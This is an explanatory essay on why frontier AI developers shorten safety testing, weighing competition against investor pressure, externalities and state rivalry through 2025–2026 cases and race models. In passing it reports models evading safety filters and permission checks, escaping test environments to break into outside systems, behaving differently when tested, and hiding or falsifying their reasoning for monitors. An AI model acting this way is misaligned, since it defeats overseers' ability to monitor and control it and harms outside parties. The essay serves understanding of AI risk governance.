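# Why AI developers release systems before their safety is understood: competition and the deeper causes proposed instead

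## What counts as rushed deployment and what it takes to explain it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable current artificial intelligence models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. These companies test their models for dangers before release and publish rules for doing so, but developers have also shortened the tests and loosened the rules. Most of them give competition as the reason, saying that a company that waits loses ground to one that does not. Others have proposed causes behind the competition: harm that firms do not pay for, the demands of investors, beliefs about how dangerous AI is, rivalry between states, and capitalism itself. Choosing among these explanations requires a clear definition of a rushed release and a way to tell whether a proposed cause has any effect.

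### From training to release

An AI model is a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. In post-training, the developer refines the model by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The developer then builds a product around the model, with a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages and notes that they overlap in practice, as developers go back and forth between refining a model and testing it.

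Before a launch, evaluators run the model through standard tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Red teams act as attackers and look for ways round the model's restrictions. If the tests reveal a danger or cannot rule one out, the developer adds safeguards, such as further training in refusing certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who may use the product. It can also release the model to a small group of users before everyone else. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated written plans for this work, known in the industry as frontier safety frameworks. The plans centre on if-then commitments, in which the company promises to put a stated protection in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability.

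Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a developer's own report on its tests, gives a recent example. It covers one model in two forms with identical weights. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators, including the research group METR. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

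Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release test results do not reliably predict what a model will do after release, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little access or few resources. With more time, a developer can learn more about a system but can never be certain that it is safe, so every release depends on someone's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. There is no established mechanism for checking that judgement before launch.

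### Use inside the company

AI companies usually start using a model well before the public sees it. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Staff use such models to write code, produce training data and help build the next model.

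Internal use counts as deployment because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. A model with access to a company's research systems could, if its goals have gone wrong or an intruder has tampered with it, skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists these dangers and argues for a broader definition. It counts any model that does sensitive work inside the developer, even one that the public can also use, since a model already on sale may be doing the riskiest work in-house. That is a good reason to use the broader definition for disclosure. Judging whether a deployment was rushed depends on when the model began real work and how much its developer knew by then, so the narrower definition, which leaves out models the public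 can use, is enough here.

Stix and colleagues also describe a motive. A model that speeds up AI research helps the leading company extend its lead, so the company is strongly tempted to use it early and to keep it from everyone else. There are few outside checks on internal use. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, but according to Charnock and colleagues the law does not specify what they must disclose about it. Some problems are discovered only through internal use. While monitoring its staff's work with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a task, though in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored.

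### When speed becomes haste

Deployment is rushed when a developer puts a system to use before doing the safety work that the developer or a competent outsider would judge necessary given more time. By this definition, a deployment is rushed when the company's own testers would want to keep testing if they had no deadline. The definition includes the outsider's judgment because otherwise a developer convinced that its model is harmless would never count as rushing, however little it had tested.

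Competent outsiders disagree about how strict the standard for release should be. Developers of frontier AI decide on release by asking whether the risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers in other safety-critical fields often have to show that they cannot reasonably reduce the risk any further. Far more AI releases would count as rushed by that stricter standard. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* offers a usable middle position. It is part of a voluntary code for complying with the European Union's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code. Under the chapter, a developer identifies the serious risks before putting a model on the market, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for tests that missed something and safeguards that may fail. If a risk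 is not acceptable, the developer adds protections and repeats the process.

The same document shows how a release can be quick without being rushed. Suppose a company trains a large model and a smaller one together, as in the example of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet given in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The large model goes through the full assessment. If the smaller one qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", it can follow within days and with much less testing, because the developer did most of the work on the large model. It qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the large model on tests of general and dangerous abilities (give or take a negligible margin), and nothing known about its behaviour or safeguards points to a materially greater risk.

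A slow release can still be rushed. In an invented example, a company finishes a model in January and launches it in December. Its engineers spend the months between making the model cheaper to run and its sales staff sign up customers, while two people test it for dangerous abilities, in English only. Safeguards can fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data, so any competent tester with more time would have tried other languages. Hardly any of the eleven months went to safety. If the company also put the untested model to work on the company's training code in February, that was a rushed deployment ten months before the launch.

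A release can also do great harm without being rushed, if the developer took every precaution known to experts and still missed the danger. This will happen because testing methods are immature, and after an accident it may be hard to tell whether the developer hurried or nobody knew how to find the problem.

### Pressure, and what lies behind it

In most accounts, the proximate cause, meaning the one nearest to the decision, is competitive pressure. A developer is under this pressure when it expects to lose customers, staff, money or influence if it slows down while rivals do not. A developer that wrongly believes a rival is about to launch feels the same pressure as one that is right.

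An upstream cause is a condition that creates or strengthens competitive pressure, or that would lead developers to rush even without it. For example, investors who abandon whichever company comes second would strengthen the pressure. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch in June has a reason to rush even without a rival.

Nearly all the proposed explanations draw on two ideas from economics. One is the externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision. A factory that dumps waste into a river does not pay for the fish it kills downstream, so it produces more waste than it would if it had to pay. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI model to make sexual images of a real person without consent, which causes the victim psychological and social harm that the product's price does not include. Similarly, a developer that launches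 early keeps the early revenue but shares the danger with everyone else, which could lead even a monopolist to rush.

The other idea is the collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and helps bring about a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. For example, two developers might both prefer that each of them test for twelve weeks rather than four. If one fears that the other will launch early and take the customers, it cuts its own testing. The other reasons the same way, and both test for only four weeks. Whether a promise from the rival would be enough to prevent this depends on the details, which game theorists have worked out for several versions of the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, notes that legal liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable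 systems can all change the outcome.

The remedies differ too. A binding agreement among all developers would solve their collective action problem, but they would choose the amount of testing that suited them, and outsiders could still bear a large share of the risk.

### Taking one cause away

To tell whether a condition contributes to rushed deployment or just happens to be present, we can ask how much the rush would ease, if at all, without it. Removing the condition also means removing its effects, while leaving everything that has another source unchanged. Removing investors' demands, for example, also removes their share of the competitive pressure. If that share stayed in place, no upstream cause that works through competition could pass the test.

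Nobody can remove this condition from the real industry, so the evidence has to come from mathematical models, laboratory games, and comparisons with places where it is missing.

The answers also need careful reading, because causes can work jointly. Suppose a company needs twelve weeks to test a model properly, and a large contract will go to whoever launches first. With no rival, the company takes the full twelve weeks and still gets the contract. With a rival but no contract, and enough customers for both, it again has no reason to hurry. With both a rival and the contract, each company cuts its testing to four weeks. Removing either the rival or the contract would restore all eight lost weeks, so each cause accounts for 100 percent of the haste and the shares add up to 200 percent.

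The sum can also be too low. If an investor's deadline and a rival's launch fall on the same day, and either alone would have cut testing from twelve weeks to four, then removing only one changes nothing. Each seems to contribute zero, though removing both would restore the twelve weeks. An upstream cause can therefore fail the test even when it is strong enough to produce haste by itself, so causes have to be removed together as well as one at a time.

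*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this kind of test to a mathematical model of three developers. Two forces make them hurry. The first is the contest, the incentive to gain a prize at a rival's expense, and the second is the hazard externality, the danger that a developer's speed creates for others and that the developer therefore doesn't take into account. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one speed limit for all three, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 percent.

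Removing the contest first closes over 90 percent of the gap between those two probabilities. Gan's average for the contest's share over the two orders is 65 percent, which implies that removing the externality first would close more than 60 percent of the gap and leave less than 40 percent to the contest. The two effects overlap because each force strengthens the other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the contest's average share drops to 44 percent. Any claim that competition causes a fixed percentage of the haste leaves out the order of removal, which matters a great deal here.

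### The candidates

Competition between developers is the explanation with the broadest support. Developers cite it themselves, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists it as a risk in its own right because it makes unsafe releases more likely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who lagged behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, attribute the race to market structure. They argue that above a critical market size, firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) even though they can expect to lose by reaching it. Gan and Bengio and colleagues cite both competition and harm to outsiders that developers don't pay for. Some critics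 of the companies instead blame investors, owners and internal targets. Others emphasise what developers believe about the danger, a view that fits the title of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about the familiar excuse that "we" would stop if "they" did. Strategists point to rivalry between states, which Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models as a game between the United States and China. Critics of capitalism hold that fears about AI are really fears about capitalism, and their opponents reply that the same haste would arise under any economic system.

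## What developers have done, and the reasons they gave

### Months of testing become days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its new models from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. According to TechBriefly's summary of the report, *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), they said testers had six months to test GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and found worrying abilities only after two months. Testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

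A one-week test of GPT-4 would probably have missed what the testers eventually found. A week may still have been enough for o3, because by 2025 testers had two more years of practice and OpenAI said it had automated part of the work. But o3 was also a much stronger model, with more to test and more ways to do harm. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", one tester said, a remark repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

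OpenAI had also left out a kind of test it had earlier promised to run. In this test, staff train a copy of the model further on specialist material, such as dangerous biology, to learn how much harm a determined person could do with it. The work needs purpose-built data and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, gave a result for the older GPT-4o but for nothing newer. OpenAI also ran some tests on "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model, rather than on the version it released. A former technical employee called that bad practice.

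OpenAI did not accept that it was hurrying. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no common standard required the extra training. The testers, rather than the company, blamed competition, and named Meta, Google, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek as the rivals OpenAI wanted to stay ahead of. Their account is more credible because they had no obvious reason to make excuses for management. But although they knew how short the deadline was, they may have been guessing why management set it.

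Competition could explain this case well, but so could other causes. Between the releases of GPT-4 and o3, OpenAI's rivals grew stronger, but its own value also rose to $300 billion, and its investors' expectations presumably rose too. A biological attack would mostly harm people who are neither OpenAI's customers nor its owners, and no American law required the company to test for that risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, and added, "And they're all in a rush." Internal measures of success may also have mattered, as they did that same month when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively.

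### Promises that depend on rivals

Days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous abilities. OpenAI now said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". It also reported that Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure really governed the company's decisions.

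Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to pause. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The policy, first published in 2023, had been the model for such frameworks across the industry.

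Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the protections Anthropic plans for itself from a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter protections that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy's introduction attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models.

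In the same passage Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of consequences it expected but had not experienced. Its explanation is hard to check because it could not point to a pause that had let a careless rival take over.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition when it announced the new version. It said that the old thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still unclear, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly, that the political climate had turned against regulation,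 and that the strictest protections might be impossible for a single company. RAND, an American research organisation, had judged that guarding a model's weights against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Even without rivals, Anthropic would have had to choose between a pause of unknown length and a change of policy. RAND's judgement would still stand, because it concerns spies rather than market competitors, and the tests would be just as ambiguous. Competition explains why Anthropic thought that pausing alone would make the world less safe, but not why it expected to fail the conditions for avoiding a pause. A monopolist with salaries and chips to pay for might also have rewritten the policy.

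Anthropic replaced the old promise with an appendix of commitments that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models. In the current version, that roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that appear to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic has strong evidence of | What it then promises |
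|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close to one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed the protection those competitors achieve, and to delay until it does |
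| A competitor uses a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay anything |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race where even one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for exactly that situation. The evidence will also be hard to get, because other companies may not have announced the models that matter. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

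The current version is 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026 and still listed as the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. It keeps all three commitments. It also says, as version 3.0 did not, that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in other circumstances too. Anthropic first added this point in version 3.1, in April, and described it as a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The 2023 promise was valuable because it removed Anthropic's freedom to continue, whereas every company is already free to pause.

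### Restraint in the same race

If competition made waiting impossible, no developer would wait. Yet in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held models back, sometimes at considerable cost.

In April Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likens this to OpenAI's decision five months later to give businesses early access to a model with dangerous hacking abilities so that they could fix their weaknesses first. Restricting a release costs a developer less than giving it up, because the developer can still charge the chosen customers, use the model for its own work and show how strong it is. Anthropic also found a way to sell to the public later, for example with Fable 5.1, the more tightly safeguarded form of Mythos 5.1. Mythos is therefore good evidence that a developer can delay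 public release in a close race, but weaker evidence that it will accept a large loss.

OpenAI gave up more in its decisions about Astra. In July, some of its other models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

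On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs involving Astra.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all such training and testing of its stronger models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.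 It also moved risky work into more isolated environments, which it said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The halt was brief. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the slowdown. Selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had said it would keep the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company said it had significantly strengthened protections against harmful hacking.

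It isn't clear from the sixteen days whether the release was rushed. Much of the work was engineering, such as isolating networks and extending monitoring, which a large company can do quickly if it assigns enough people. Alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, is harder to finish on a schedule. Later in September, OpenAI called off the October launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including tests of honesty. It "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quote in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This decision is better evidence of restraint than the August halt because OpenAI gave up a planned launch date, although it had less to lose with GPT-6 Astra already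 on sale.

A company in a race might do this partly because some of the danger now affected the company too. The break-in at Hugging Face embarrassed OpenAI as well as hurting the victim, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it a bad time for another incident. Andrew Freedman, head of the safety non-profit Fathom, gave staffing as another reason, arguing in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave if the company did not pause. Several senior people had already gone, including Heidecke, who had defended the company's testing in 2025. Competition for researchers can therefore make a developer more cautious, even though competition for customers pushes it to move faster.

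Anthropic faced much the same market but decided differently. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it said, based on a 186-page report, that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the report's safeguards. Its own models had also got into outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet. Competition alone can't explain opposite decisions in the same week. The companies may have judged their own safeguards differently, or OpenAI may have had more to fix.

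The episode was also a small test of the fear behind Anthropic's new policy, that slowing down would hand the lead to a less careful company. One leading developer slowed down while its closest rival did not. Little more than two weeks later, the developer that had slowed down released a model that it said surpassed the rival's best. The short halt did not hand the rival the lead, but this doesn't show whether a six-month halt would.

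By November Anthropic was slowing down as well. In an essay published on November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

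Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Its shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose about 7 percent when trading opened after the announcement. Investors did not visibly punish the delay, though a single morning's price is weak evidence and the announcement contained other news.

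In the essay, Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Its chief executive would therefore accept a delay four to six times as long if it bound everyone. This ratio is only a rough measure of competitive pressure, because Anthropic describes its own wait as an experiment and a company can ask for a strict law that it doesn't expect to pass. But it is what one would expect if competition shortens the delay a developer will accept without eliminating it.

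### A joint letter and worried staff

By then the companies had jointly said that they wanted more time. In August, Axios reported that all the frontier AI companies had signed a July 2026 letter called Pacing the Frontier. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described it as developers giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to, rather than as a fixed delay.

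Companies that say they want to slow down but mostly keep going may be facing a collective action problem, or they may be practicing good public relations. A company with no intention of slowing down could sign a letter as easily as one desperate to slow down. Axios noted at the time that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The letter shows that the industry had found a position its members could all state in public, but the delays of August, September and November are better evidence of what they would do.

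In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some of them had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies permanently, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

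Researchers and other employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought that their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Either the pursuit of profit or a mistaken view of the risks could make a company hurry even if it had no rivals. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If a company stops selling its best models but lets them do its research, the risk remains inside the company.

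The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But many of the sources presumably own shares in their companies and would lose money if releases stopped. They were also worried about a decision that had not yet been made. Within a week Anthropic announced its delay, so in that case at least, its executives did not simply choose to release quickly.

### How far to trust the companies' explanation

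A developer benefits from blaming its rivals for its haste. No single company then appears to be at fault, and a rule for the whole industry seems the natural remedy. An established company may find such a rule easier to comply with than a newcomer would. Critics on both the right and the left have made accusations of this kind.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies bend public rules to their own advantage. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made a similar charge in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared AI executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, and said they want a government-approved cartel, protected from start-ups and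 freely available software. Andreessen has an interest too, since his firm invests in start-ups that such rules might burden. Cory Doctorow, a writer and critic of the big technology companies, has long argued that warnings about all-powerful AI also serve as advertising for the people who sell it.

These critics mostly dispute how dangerous AI is, or who would gain from regulating it. Even if they are right about both, competition might still be why OpenAI gave its testers a week. Tegmark and Marcus, by contrast, think the companies fail to keep their safety promises under competitive pressure. They accept the companies' explanation but condemn the companies for acting this way.

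The charge of regulatory capture can be partly checked against what the companies ask for. A developer that wanted protection would be expected to seek a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. In passages of the November essay quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei instead says that states should mostly remain free to go further than federal law and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from liability. Anthropic's scaling policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. However, a company of Anthropic's size can more easily afford audits and resident evaluators, and a speed limit could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it begins. The evidence counts against the crudest version of the charge but does not rule out a milder one.

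Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responds to the suspicion of excuse-making by saying that the company competes in a way that makes its rivals safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but says that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it, mostly through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and has voluntarily begun to work with resident evaluators, which the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since encouraged across the industry.

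Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, is only partly persuaded. He agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it does not, and that sometimes circumstances leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. The deeper objection is to leading the race at all. Amodei admits that a company can best raise its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. A company that chooses to lead for the sake of safety therefore adds to the pressure that it and its rivals later give as their reason for hurrying. Mowshowitz doesn't think the benefit justifies this, because he considers even the industry's best safety practices far from good enough.

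The competitive pressure is still real despite that objection. Each developer can truthfully say that the others would continue without it, even though it is also one of the competitors the others point to. But the objection weakens competition as an excuse, because the pressure comes partly from decisions made by the people who cite it.

Amodei also presents competition as only one of his reasons for not stopping. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he cites the technology's benefits and his belief that AI can be built safely. He writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If that is true, Anthropic's rivals can make it hurry only while its leaders think the danger is manageable.

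## How competition between developers produces haste

One argument holds that competition keeps even a company that fears its own technology from testing it thoroughly. It assumes that there is a prize for being first and that a rival is so close that even a short delay could lose the company its lead. Money, chips and staff that go into safety cannot also go into speed. The company therefore cuts safety until a further cut would endanger its own project more than it would improve the chance of winning, and each cut gives the rival a reason to cut too.

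### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, expresses this argument as a mathematical model. It appeared in a journal in 2016, and researchers have since built on it or disputed it in their own models of AI races.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

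Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. What a team gets when a rival succeeds depends on enmity, a number from 0 (the team doesn't mind who builds the AI) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster). Teams' capabilities range from 0 to a maximum µ, which measures how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, which can overturn almost any lead when µ is 1 but very few when µ is 10.

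Suppose there are two teams, capabilities can reach 2, and enmity is 1. Team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.1, and both know this. If A chooses a safety level of 0.7, it scores 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8, and B can win by setting its own level just under 0.3. B would then run a risk of disaster of just over 70 percent, but it prefers that to losing, because at full enmity a loss is worth nothing to it. To be sure of winning, A must lower its safety level to 0.4, which raises its score to 1.1, the most B can reach with no precautions at all. A still wins, as it would have if neither team had cut precautions, but it now runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. With a lead of at least one point, A could have taken every precaution and still won.

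The paper's most surprising result is that the teams can be safer when they know less. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium (where no team can gain by changing its choice alone) each sets its safety level at half its capability. A chooses 0.75, so the risk is 25 percent. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, both take every precaution. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also make the team's AI one percentage point more likely to fail in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so the team would gain nothing.

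These figures are for one pair of teams. The paper's formulas also give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities that teams might have, here with a maximum of 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

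Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and adding a third team makes it more dangerous. In every row, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues call the added danger from knowing more an information hazard. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, a race in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities can be safer than one in which each knows only its own. With two teams, a maximum capability of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when teams know all capabilities and 78 percent when each knows only its own.

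Later work made the information result look less general. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. When states learn their rivals' capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close drastically reduce safety to win. In this model, public information can be less risky than private information. *Information in risky technology races*, a forum post about research of this kind, warns against relying too much on any single race model, including the researchers' own.

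In both models, a close race is dangerous. Whether openness would help frontier developers therefore depends on what they would learn from it. If the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Anthropic's chief executive believes, openness would mostly confirm that the race is close.

### Where the prize comes from

The Oxford model describes a race with a single finishing line. Real developers sell one AI model after another, so being first with any one of them matters only if the advantage lasts. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several ways it could. Early users supply prompts and corrections that help the developer improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. A company with a stronger model can use it to build the next one sooner. Once an AI agent has learned a customer's habits and become part of the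 customer's work, changing supplier becomes difficult.

The value of a small lead matters as much as the size of the prize. An online essay, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, starts with a simple model in which two players divide equal resources between safety and capabilities, and attributes the resulting race to unrealistic assumptions. If the slightly faster player always takes everything, a tiny cut in safety can win the entire prize. If being slightly faster only makes winning slightly more likely, a tiny cut gains very little, and a company that values its own survival may decide against it.

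In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players compete for a prize by loosening the restrictions on a technology to make it stronger. If the strongest player wins reliably enough, every player drops all restrictions, even when the prize is trivial compared with the harm of a catastrophe. However reliably the strongest player wins, all players end up with equally loose restrictions, and how loose depends only on the player who wants the prize most.

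The AI market probably lies between these extremes. Several developers sell strong models at once, which suggests that being first is not yet decisive. But if models begin to do most of the work of building their successors, even a lead of a few months could become hard to reverse, and the incentive to be first would grow just as the systems became more dangerous.

### Joining a race that is not worth winning

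In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and doom becomes more likely if any firm reaches that goal.

Simple arithmetic suggests that a firm has more reason to hurry when it has more rivals. A firm without rivals would get the prize anyway, so hurrying only brings it sooner. If a firm with one equal rival becomes 10 percent faster, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, an improvement of about 5 percent. With three equal rivals, the same speedup raises its chance from 25 to 26.8 percent, an improvement of about 7 percent. If the precautions it gave up matter only when its own AI comes first,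 the firm should weigh the extra danger against this proportional improvement.

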